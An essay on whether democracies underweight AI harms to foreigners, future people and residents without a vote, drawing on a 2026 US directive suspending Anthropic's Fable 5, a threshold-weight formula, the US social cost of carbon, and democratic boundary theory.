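# Do Democracies Underweight AI Risks to Foreigners, Future People and Residents Without a Vote?

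## People affected by AI decisions who have no vote on them

National governments, and the companies answerable to them, decide how developers may build, release, use and export artificial intelligence. Many of the people those decisions could harm have no vote in the country that makes them. They may live abroad, live in the country without the right to vote, or not have been born yet. Whether democracies give enough weight to these harms is partly a factual question about what elected governments respond to, and partly an ethical question about what a state owes people outside its electorate.

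On June 12, 2026, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a related model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The bar covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. The government feared "jailbreaking", in which hostile users might get past the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed this, writing that it had seen only a narrow technique, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed its export controls on Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*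 (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos went back first to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, and Fable then returned to users worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Suppose the government had been right to worry, and an attacker later used Fable to lock a hospital's computers. If the hospital were in rural Ohio, most of its adult patients could express their anger by voting, though immigrants without citizenship could not. If it were in Ghana and ran the same software, almost none of its patients could vote in American elections, and it would not have been among the US-based organizations that regained access to Mythos first. The effect on people born in 2060 is less direct and more speculative. The hospital attack itself would do little to them, but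 Fable's release could affect them if it began damage that lasted for decades, or if it set a precedent for light testing that governments later applied to more dangerous models.

The ban also affected people without a vote, so strict rules can disadvantage outsiders too. Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the directive targeted the foreign users among them.

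### Externalities and the three groups

Economists call the damage to the Ghanaian hospital an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party deciding. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had a brake fault. Failing brakes endanger the people in the car, and a carmaker that sells dangerous cars will lose customers. But they also endanger pedestrians, who are not customers. Askell and her co-authors expect companies to spend too little on preventing pedestrians' injuries, because the company's losses from those injuries are not in proportion to the harm. The usual remedy is liability rules and safety regulation, which give the company a reason to prevent them.

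That cure depends on a government, and most of the pedestrians in the Volkswagen case can vote in its elections. The harm is external to the company but falls on the electorate. The attack in Ghana is external to both, since it need not affect Anthropic's customers or American voters. Benefits can also fall outside the electorate. The US government set up a clearinghouse in July 2026 to help find software flaws and distribute patches. A patch for widely used software also protects the Ghanaian hospital, but US officials don't have to count that benefit when deciding how much to spend.

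People without a vote are those who are affected by a government's decision but cannot vote in that country. The term excludes eligible voters who don't vote. The June directive treated "foreign nationals" as a single class, but their political position depends a good deal on where they live.

Foreigners abroad have their own governments, which can test models, regulate what companies sell on their territory, and bargain. But these governments' power over a responsible party in another country is uncertain. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and law should apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American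 model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the country can fairly easily apply its law to the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

Even a close ally's access to AI models can depend on another government's discretion. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before launch. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the administration had made sure that American systems were secure. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation given for putting American review first: "Because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request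 by October 11, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A foreign government can therefore regain access, but most have less to bargain with than Britain does. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes that the world outside America and China has little say in how AI is governed.

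Future people have no government, and they cannot bargain, sue, protest or threaten to vote anyone out. By the time they can, the officials who made the decision will have left office long ago. They are protected only if people alive now choose to protect them.

Disenfranchised residents include immigrants without citizenship, children and, in some countries, prisoners. They live among voters and use the same hospitals and power grids, so much of what protects voters also protects them, without anyone intending it. They also often have relatives who vote. But a state has powers over noncitizens that it lacks over citizens, most importantly deportation, and it can use technology to target them specifically.

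### Who decides about frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the US federal government has more direct power over their models than any other government. On paper, it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 as Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also rules out reading the framework as authority for a mandatory license.

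Practice has gone further than the text. The directive against Fable and Mythos came ten days after the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) records. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. (The CNBC article also appears as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).)

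The rules are hard to inspect. The White House finished its testing framework by early August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner could not establish whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and judges who has crossed it, and that no public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner. The system was still changing in late October, when a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping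 the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

American voters therefore have only limited control over the decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, described the June arrangements as "No law. No process. No oversight." Her constituents at least had a representative in Congress who could object on their behalf.

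Companies still choose what to train, how much to test and, within whatever limits the government sets, whom to serve first. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, a limited set of organizations would get access on the first day, and subscribers on the main paid plans would get it over the following days.

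Other governments also have power over the same companies or their rivals. California regulates frontier developers through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and how the state carries out the law affects AI governance around the world, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. Even Texans have no vote in California, though they do vote for the Congress that could override the state. The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for AI systems depending on their risk tier, and Tran notes that it may influence law elsewhere. China's government has authority over the American companies' main competitors. It does not face competitive national elections, so an argument about what voters reward does not apply to it directly.

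### Shared and separable harms

Some AI dangers are shared harms, meaning they would affect both voters and people without a vote. The clearest example is a global catastrophe. Tran gives the example of AI-enabled military or nuclear systems that start or escalate a conflict on their own, with consequences that no single state could manage. A government that cared only about its own voters would still have a reason to prevent such a conflict, and doing so would also protect foreigners and future generations.

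A separable harm is one that can fall on people without a vote while sparing voters. Surveillance tools sold abroad are an example. Askell and colleagues relay a warning from Microsoft that facial recognition could be used to violate people's privacy or suppress their political speech. If a company sells such a system to a foreign police force that uses it to identify protesters in a crowd, the exporting country gets the revenue, while the risk of arrest falls on people who can't vote there.

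Military use can work the same way. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026, after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove recounts. A weapon that selects targets without a human decision may keep a country's own soldiers out of danger, while its mistakes kill bystanders somewhere else. (Surveillance is a less clean case, because a government can turn it on its own voters.)

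Automated decisions about migrants can harm people within a country who cannot vote there, while leaving most voters unaffected. For example, an immigration agency might use software to score asylum claims. If the software wrongly marks a true claim as false, the applicant, who is by definition not a citizen, may be deported into danger. Voters feel the error only if they are the applicant's spouse, employer or friend.

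The labels "shared" and "separable" describe who a harm falls on, and one technology can produce both kinds. Cyberattacks of the kind the US government feared from Fable are partly shared, because any country can suffer one, and partly separable, because a government can protect its own hospitals first. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities strengthen their defenses. The remaining harm becomes more separable as a government protects its own people better.

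### The argument

The case that democracies will neglect these people has three premises.

1. Elected governments weigh a harm mainly by how far it touches voters.
2. Part of AI's harm falls on people without a vote.
3. Nothing else supplies the missing weight.

Therefore national AI governance will underweight harms to people without a vote.

"Weight" means how much a government counts a harm to one group relative to an equal harm to its voters. A government underweights a harm when it gives the harm less weight than some standard requires, so the conclusion is incomplete without a specified standard. Equal weight is the most demanding of the usual standards. Someone who thinks a state may put its own citizens first will choose a lower standard, and could accept all three premises while denying that the resulting policy wrongs anyone.

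In the first premise, "touches" has to mean that the harm falls on voters themselves. If it also covered their distress at what happens to strangers, almost any generous policy would confirm the premise, making it nearly untestable. Voters' concern for others therefore belongs under the third premise, among the things that might supply the missing weight. The first premise is also a deliberate simplification. Askell and colleagues make a similar one when they treat AI companies as if they were motivated only by profit. They do not find that plausible, since companies consist of people who care about the effects of their products, but it lets them analyze a kind of worst case. Ministers and civil servants have consciences too. The word "mainly" allows for this, and how much their consciences affect policy is an empirical question.

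Hardly anyone would deny the second premise, but people disagree about how much of the serious danger from AI is shared by voters and nonvoters. If nearly all of it is shared, a government that protects its voters well will also protect most other people, but it may not if a large part of the danger can fall on nonvoters alone.

The third premise is the easiest to refute, because one adequate substitute for the vote would be enough. Possible substitutes include voters' altruism, courts, treaties, officials whose job is to speak for people who cannot vote, and pressure from foreign governments. A substitute might work for one group but not another, so the argument could be sound for future people and unsound for foreigners, or the reverse. For example, a treaty between two states can protect the citizens of both but do nothing for an asylum seeker whose own government is the danger, and no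 foreign ministry negotiates for future people.

Democracies may underweight AI risks to people without a vote and still do better than autocracies. The standard is how much those people should count, and a government without elections might fall further short of it.

Each premise can be tested. Comparing policy before and after a group gained the vote helps test the first. Pollution near borders and exports of arms and surveillance equipment help test the first and third together, because governments have long had to decide what to do about these harms, which fall mostly on other countries' voters.

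## How to measure the weight a government gives a harm

Suppose a government could require safety tests that would cost the country $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm worldwide. If only $4 billion of that harm would fall on its own voters, the tests are a bad deal for those voters but a very good one for the world. Whether the government requires them depends on how much weight it gives everyone else's losses, which we can express as a number using simple algebra.

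Let C be the cost to the country, H the worldwide harm that the policy prevents, and s the share of the harm that would have fallen on voters. Voters then gain sH, and people without a vote gain (1 − s)H. A government that gives those people a weight of w adopts the policy if

sH + w(1 − s)H > C

To find the weight at which the government would be indifferent, replace the inequality with an equals sign, subtract sH from both sides and divide by (1 − s)H:

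w* = (C − sH) / ((1 − s)H)

This is the threshold weight. In the example, s is 4%, roughly the American share of the world's population, so w* is (10 − 4) / 96, or 6.25%. A government that counted a foreigner's loss at more than one-sixteenth of a voter's would require the tests.

The threshold rises with the cost. For the same $100 billion of harm:

| Cost to the country | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
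| $4 billion | 0% |
| $10 billion | 6.25% |
| $28 billion | 25% |
| $52 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | 100% |

If the policy costs $4 billion, the voters' own share of the benefit covers it, so even a government that gave no weight to anyone else would go ahead. Below $4 billion the threshold is negative, and a government would refuse only if it wanted outsiders harmed. Above $100 billion the policy costs more than the harm it prevents, so even a government that counted everyone equally would refuse.

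A government that gives little weight to harm to others can therefore still adopt a policy if the harm is large compared with the cost. If the tests prevented $200 billion of harm for the same $10 billion, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and at $250 billion it would be zero. But a government with a weight of 10% would pay only up to $13.6 billion to prevent the original $100 billion of harm. It would reject every policy costing between $13.6 billion and $100 billion, all of which an impartial government would adopt.

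The formula uses one weight for everyone without a vote, though a government might care a good deal about resident children and hardly at all about foreigners. If a policy also harms outsiders, as the June ban on Fable did, that loss has to be subtracted from their benefit. A single decision gives only a bound on the weight. Refusing the $10 billion tests implies a weight below 6.25% if officials accepted those estimates of C, H and s, which they may not have.

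### Four things that resemble underweighting

A government can refuse to protect foreigners even if it doesn't give them a low weight. The other explanations for a refusal involve different parts of the formula, so the evidence for them is different.

Officials may misjudge the risk for everyone. A government that gives the harm a weight of 25% would require the tests if it believed they prevented $100 billion of harm, but not if it believed they prevented $20 billion. Misjudgment can be distinguished from a low weight by looking at how the government handles the same danger when voters are exposed, because a mistake about the risk would leave voters as badly protected as anyone else. If a government makes companies fit a safeguard to products sold at home but waives it for exports, it evidently understands the danger.

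Capture by industry, where companies get officials to count business costs at more than they are worth to the country, shows up in policies that would pay for themselves through voters' gains alone. Low regard for foreigners cannot explain refusing one of these, because the threshold is already zero or below. If the refusals cluster where a well-organized industry would bear the cost, capture becomes the likelier explanation. (A government can of course be captured and indifferent to foreigners at once.)

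A government may also fail to act because it can achieve little alone. If a foreign rival would supply the same product the next day, an export ban prevents little harm, however much the government cares. A better test is how it behaves when it controls the only supply or when its rivals offer to stop as well. If futility was all that held it back, it should then act, but a government that gives foreigners little weight will be no keener on a joint ban than on a unilateral one, unless the joint ban also protects its voters.

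The last possibility is open priority for citizens, in which the government gives foreigners less weight and admits it. Researchers can then compare the weight it declares with the weight its decisions imply. Suppose a government says it gives harm to foreigners 20% of the weight it gives the same harm to citizens. If its decisions match, it meets its own standard but falls short of equal weight. If they imply only 2%, it underweights the harm by both standards. Measurement can't settle whether any such priority is justified, because that is an ethical question.

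This last comparison needs a government that states how much foreigners count. For one pollutant, the United States has done so.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the net harm from emitting one metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) explains the method. Analysts run a model of the economy and the climate twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions. They add up the extra damage in all later years, discounted to the year of the pulse. Agencies use the result to value rules that cut emissions. EPA began doing this regularly after a 2008 case in which a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Transportation Department had given no value to lower emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied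 but held that the value "is certainly not zero".

Counting damage worldwide gives foreigners a weight of 1, while counting only damage inside the United States gives foreigners abroad a weight of 0. Fraas observes that recent administrations have split on which figure to use.

| Period | Damage counted | Cost per ton emitted in 2020 | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Worldwide | $50 | 3% |
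| 2017–2020 | Inside the US | $7 | 3% |
| From 2021 (interim) | Worldwide | $51 | 3% |
| 2023 update | Worldwide | $190 | 2%, declining over time |
| Since 2025 | Inside the US, unless the law requires more | No official figure | None set |

The first two figures come from GAO, the audit office of Congress, in 2018 dollars, and the next two from EPA, in 2020 dollars. GAO held the discount rate at 3%, so the drop from $50 to $7 comes only from leaving out damage abroad. In the models of the time, about 14% of the harm fell inside the United States. EPA's analyses in those years also used a 7% rate, which gives much less weight to harm to future people than a 3% rate does. Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) pointed out that in the analysis for repealing the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power stations, the two changes together cut the figure from $45 to as low as $1. EPA still reported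 worldwide values in side calculations.

The earlier $51 estimate already counted harm to foreigners in full. According to EPA, lowering the constant discount rate from 3% to 2% would have raised that estimate to $121, and newer methods and data account for the rest of the rise to $190. So a higher social cost of carbon doesn't necessarily mean that a government gives more weight to people abroad.

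The domestic figure also doesn't separate voters from nonvoters. It includes damage to immigrants and children living in the United States, and leaves out most damage to the roughly 9 million Americans abroad, many of whom can vote. In this case, foreigners overseas get a weight of zero, while residents without a vote count in full.

Even for carbon, the share of harm that falls on Americans is uncertain. EPA put the worldwide damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $230. The damage physically occurring inside the United States was $14 and $16 in two of its models, and $37 in a third that covers more types of damage. EPA warned that all three figures were probably well short of the true cost to Americans. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by EPA staff in their own names, estimates $10 to $65 from effects on American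 GDP. Adding deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99.

That uncertainty changes the threshold a lot. Take a rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $50 a ton. If Americans bear $16 of the $230 in damage from each ton, the rule is worthwhile only if the government weighs harm to foreigners at least 16% as much as harm to Americans. If Americans bear $37, the threshold is about 7%, and if they bear $99, the benefit to Americans alone exceeds the cost. These numbers are rough, since a fuller count of damage would probably raise the worldwide figure too, which would lower the first two thresholds.

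### The case for each practice

The argument for using domestic figures is that costs and benefits should be counted for the same people. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a comment on the power plant rules that an agency has to weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits to find the net benefit to the American public. Under federal guidance from 2003, agencies should similarly focus by default on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report international effects separately. This approach openly gives priority to citizens, and anyone reading an analysis from 2017 to 2020 could see it being applied.

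American agencies don't apply the principle consistently, though. EPA notes that regulatory analyses usually include the full compliance costs of companies operating in the United States, even if foreign owners or customers end up paying them. A German shareholder's loss from an American regulation is therefore counted, but a German farmer's loss from American emissions is not.

EPA's case for the worldwide figure in 2023 relied heavily on American interests. It rested partly on spillovers, meaning damage abroad that also harms Americans. When floods in Thailand interrupted production of computer and car parts in 2011, the American company Western Digital lost $199 million, and at least two carmakers had to halt or cut production in the United States. Models that count damage by where it physically happens miss such losses. Kingdon and Rennert, of the research institute Resources for the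 Future, had made the same criticism of the earlier domestic-only figure, and added that the figure ignored reciprocity.

The argument from reciprocity is that Americans gain if other governments count worldwide climate damage, and that their own government can ask for this more credibly if it does the same. A ton of carbon dioxide does Americans the same damage wherever it is emitted, and the United States emits about 12% of the world's greenhouse gases. If every country counted only the damage its emissions did at home, about 88% of the climate damage to Americans would come from countries that gave it no weight. EPA cites an estimate by the economist Matthew Kotchen that, after allowing for other countries' responses, the United States would want a worldwide carbon price based on nearly 75% of global damage. On that estimate, a government that cared only about Americans would favor the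 same policy as one that weighted harm to foreigners at a little over 70% of the same harm to Americans.

It is harder to establish how much other countries reciprocate. EPA cites a study by Houser and colleagues, who found that the rest of the world had pledged between 2.4 and 10.8 tons of cuts for each ton that the United States pledged under the Paris Agreement. But those countries may not have pledged because the United States did, and they may not deliver the cuts. Linsenmeier and colleagues come closer to measuring cause and effect. They estimate that one country's adoption of carbon pricing makes adoption elsewhere more likely. Canada adopted EPA's updated figures in April 2023. Talks with Mexico on a shared method had lapsed between 2017 and 2021, when the United States was using domestic figures. This seems like decent evidence that governments copy each other's methods, and weaker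 evidence that the copying cuts emissions.

Reciprocity also makes a published weight harder to interpret. A government may use the worldwide figure because it cares about Bangladeshis or because it wants something from Bangladesh's neighbors, and the figure is the same either way. The motive matters more for separable harms, because a protester whom police identify with imported surveillance software, for example, has nothing to offer the exporting country in return.

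### Policy since 2025

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), President Trump changed course by executive order on January 20, 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply the order in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He wrote that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases. Agencies should consider these gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and should look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Even if a court makes them quantify emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the damage.

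Clark's stated reason was uncertainty about the discount rate, future growth and population, and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. He argued that estimates this uncertain would mislead people when set beside more concrete costs. The 2023 estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 does range from $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate alone. But leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as pricing it at zero, which is less plausible than any figure in that range.

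The instruction to count only domestic effects gives foreigners a weight of zero. The refusal to put a price on climate damage excludes Americans' losses too. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that EPA has also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits Americans get from reducing ozone and fine particles.

In September 2026 the agency repealed most of the carbon standards for power plants, which EPA (2026) projects will save $310 billion. Resources for the Future had studied the proposed version and estimated a net loss to American society of $128.9 billion through 2050, counting only health effects and the power sector's finances and leaving out all climate damage. If that is right, the threshold weight for keeping the standards was below zero, so indifference to foreigners cannot by itself explain the repeal. Industry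 influence or a different view of the facts could. EPA says it was following the best reading of the Clean Air Act.

### A comparable figure for AI

It is unclear whether any government has published a comparable figure for AI, but academics have begun to analyze the costs and benefits of preventing catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published risk estimates and put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%. They argue that this justifies much more spending on prevention even if future generations count for nothing. Their estimates rest on judgment, as they acknowledge, and cover only the risk to Americans. That is the voters' share of the harm, so the estimates leave open how much a government should pay to protect anyone else.

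Carbon is also unusually easy to price, because every ton does the same damage. AI has no comparable unit, since the harm from releasing a model depends on who uses it, where, and what safeguards the victims have. If a government hasn't declared how much weight it gives foreigners, researchers have to infer it from the government's decisions, such as which systems it lets companies export and on what conditions. Each decision gives only an upper or a lower bound on that weight.

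## Who is owed a vote, and who is owed consideration

Whether democracies underweight AI risks to foreigners depends on what they owe foreigners. On one demanding view in democratic theory, foreigners have a right to take part in American decisions about AI, so a government elected only by Americans wrongs them even when it treats them well. Few political philosophers would give foreigners a vote on everything that affects them, but many think a government must take harm to foreigners into account. The argument that democracies underweight these risks needs only that weaker claim.

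### The boundary problem

Suppose a country where only men can vote holds a referendum on women's suffrage. The organizers must first decide whether women can take part, which is the question the referendum is meant to settle. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan called this "the boundary problem" and concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, because every vote requires an existing list of voters. Handing the question to another body doesn't help because, as the philosopher David Miller explains in a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), someone must first choose that body's members, and the regress has no obvious end.

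The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought each people could define itself, so outsiders might disapprove of an electorate that excluded women but shouldn't call it undemocratic. The political scientist Robert Dahl found this absurd, since it would make Britain a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012) agrees with Dahl in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, arguing that democracy rests on the idea that people are moral equals, and that this idea can help decide who should get a vote even if no vote can settle the question.

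Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, replies that a democracy's legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. But a state also decides who its citizens are, so the original problem arises again over who gets to write the citizenship law.

### The all-affected principle

In 1970 Dahl proposed the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. The argument for applying it across borders has five steps.

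1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People need a say in a decision to protect their interests, or to have the decision-makers treat them as equals.
3. So anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
4. Governments' decisions affect people abroad.
5. So people abroad should have a say in those decisions.

Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke.

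The philosopher Robert Goodin went further in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. To avoid this circularity, Goodin counted everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question that could reach the ballot. As Song observes, that means virtually everyone in the world. In a more recent paper in Bowman's volume, Goodin adds that national electorates were once a fair approximation of the people a decision affected, because neighbors affected each other far more than strangers did, but that globalization has made the approximation much worse.

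Fung and Gray (2024) describe several narrower versions of the principle in *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a volume of essays on the subject. The principle might cover companies as well as governments, or only effects on vital interests. It might give people influence in proportion to their stakes. "A say" could mean a vote, a chance to speak, or just a rule that officials must review how their decisions affect outsiders. In the most modest version, harm to people who had no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, though the real wrong may turn out to be something else, such as a violation of their rights.

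### A geoengineering project and an AI release

Fung and Gray take their test case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulfur into the upper atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. The American government in the novel is too dysfunctional to intervene, while foreign governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers. Fung and Gray ask what would follow if the American government worked well and Americans supported the project because they expected to gain. American democracy would then be functioning as designed, but the people facing the storms would have no democratic way to object.

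The all-affected principle explains what is wrong here, but a worldwide vote might not fix it. If six billion people gained slightly better weather and two billion lost their harvests, the project could win by three to one. Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle in the same volume, makes this point about minorities within a country, noting that the Navajo can vote in American elections but may lack the numbers to defend their interests. The people in the path of the storms need a limit on what a majority may do to them, which a vote doesn't provide.

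The release of Fable 5 is a harder case because it is less clear whom it affected. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or possibly affected for that person to be owed a say. Nobody could have listed the actual victims of a Fable-assisted cyberattack in advance. Fable's users were certainly affected, but most of them had little at stake. The people possibly affected include anyone whose hospital, bank or power company depends on computers. If all of them could vote, Americans would cast about 4% of the votes.

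Giving more influence to people with higher stakes seems fairer. A patient in the Ghanaian hospital would then have more say than an American who uses Fable to draft emails. But how much more depends on how likely an attack was, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that. Whoever drew up the list of voters would have to settle this dispute before anyone could vote on it. There was also very little time, since the government relaxed its ban after 18 days.

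### Objections and replies

Goodin escapes the circle by giving everyone a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries, because there is no need to ask who is affected.

The philosopher Carol Gould, in Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), limits the principle to people whose basic human rights a decision would seriously affect. She would give them "democratic input", which may fall short of a vote. This would include the hospital patients and leave out most people who only use Fable for email. Someone still has to judge whose rights are at risk, and Gould warns that existing power relationships could shape the judgment. Ian Shapiro, another defender of the principle, has pointed out that courts make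 similar judgments when they decide whether an action has harmed a person badly enough to support a claim. Song thinks such judgments would be much harder for policies that cross borders.

Song also objects that the principle is unworkable. Each decision affects different people, so each would need a new electorate. Representatives wouldn't know whom they answered to, and much of politics would turn into fights over who could vote. A permanent world electorate would avoid this instability but would dilute everyone's influence. Song cites the finding that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but this is weak evidence about a world electorate because the difference is between very small countries and all the others.

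Goodin would have everyone elect representatives to make laws on matters with wide effects, and would leave other matters to smaller bodies. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he would limit what democracies may decide, even in an ideal world, but not who may vote. He accepts that the plan may be infeasible and has suggested fallbacks. But a claim can be valid even if nobody can satisfy it in full, just as a bankrupt person still owes their debts.

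A deeper objection is that being affected by a decision doesn't give anyone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Miller has examples closer to government. Job candidates, and the employees of companies bidding for a public contract, can demand fair treatment but not a part in the decision.

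These examples all involve a benefit that the person had no prior right to. A rejected suitor loses only something he hoped for, which is less serious than the risk of death that patients face when their hospital is attacked. If the woman's wedding included fireworks over a suitor's thatched roof, he would have a serious complaint, but the natural remedy would be to move the fireworks rather than give him a vote on the wedding. So Nozick's case doesn't show that affected people have no claims, but it suggests that they are often owed protection rather than a vote.

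Some philosophers think having a say matters regardless of the result. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants didn't think the algorithm was fairer after its rules were explained, but they did after they were allowed to discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may have realized that the original division was the best available. It would also be hard to give billions of people an experience like that of these small groups.

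### The all-subjected principle

By 1989 Dahl was arguing more narrowly that an association's voters should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. This is the all-subjected principle. Miller prefers this principle for deciding who should vote, because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life. People who must live under those laws need some protection against domination, and a vote helps provide it.

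"Subject" can mean that the law binds a person or that the state can use force on them. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh takes the second view and counts threats as well as direct physical force. The two meanings give different answers about whether people whom American AI systems might harm count as subject.

| Person | Affected? | Bound by US law? | Coerced by the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum seeker in the US whose true claim software marks as false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
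| Visa applicant abroad whom software rejects | Yes | By immigration law | Abizadeh says yes, Miller no |
| Bystander abroad hit by an American autonomous weapon | Yes | No | Yes, if direct force counts |
| Protester abroad identified with American software | Yes | No | No, the local police do this |
| Patient in Ghana whose hospital is attacked using an American model | Yes | No | No |

The bystander is an awkward case for anyone who focuses on legal obligation. American law may impose no duties on them, but an American weapon can still kill them. Miller's test is whether power shapes a life by opening some options and closing others. A village that has lived for years under another country's armed drones might meet that test, but a single unexpected strike fits it less well.

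Surveillance by a foreign state is even harder to classify. An intelligence agency that uses AI to search foreigners' messages gives those people no orders, and it uses no force until it acts on what it finds. The June directive is another doubtful case. It singled out foreign nationals, but it was Anthropic that had to obey it, so most of those foreign nationals were affected by the order without being subject to it.

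Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle is nearly as expansive as its rival, because states criminalize terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen. Miller replies that few foreigners know of these laws, and that a purely hypothetical threat doesn't shape their lives. If states legislate too widely, he would rather they stop doing so than give the world a vote. His narrower reading of the principle doesn't cover many of the separable harms that AI could cause abroad.

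### The case for priority to citizens

Miller and Song both begin with what a democracy needs to work, and both emphasize political equality and solidarity. The minority usually loses a single vote, but over many votes in a stable electorate, someone who loses on roads may win on schools, so people can have more equal influence. Miller thinks existing states often provide these conditions because their residents' interests are closely linked.

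Song takes solidarity to mean that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. Voters will then give up a position they care about and expect others to do the same for them later, and richer voters will support food stamps and medical care for people who are worse off. Song adds that the state protects the rights democracy depends on, and that its representatives know in advance whom they answer to.

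Fung and Gray report another of Stilz's arguments, which appeals to self-rule. A group with shared values and priorities could lose the ability to govern itself if outsiders who don't share them gained influence. In a world electorate, Americans could not choose their own health insurance system. Ghanaians, who make up less than half a percent of the world's population, would have even less control over theirs.

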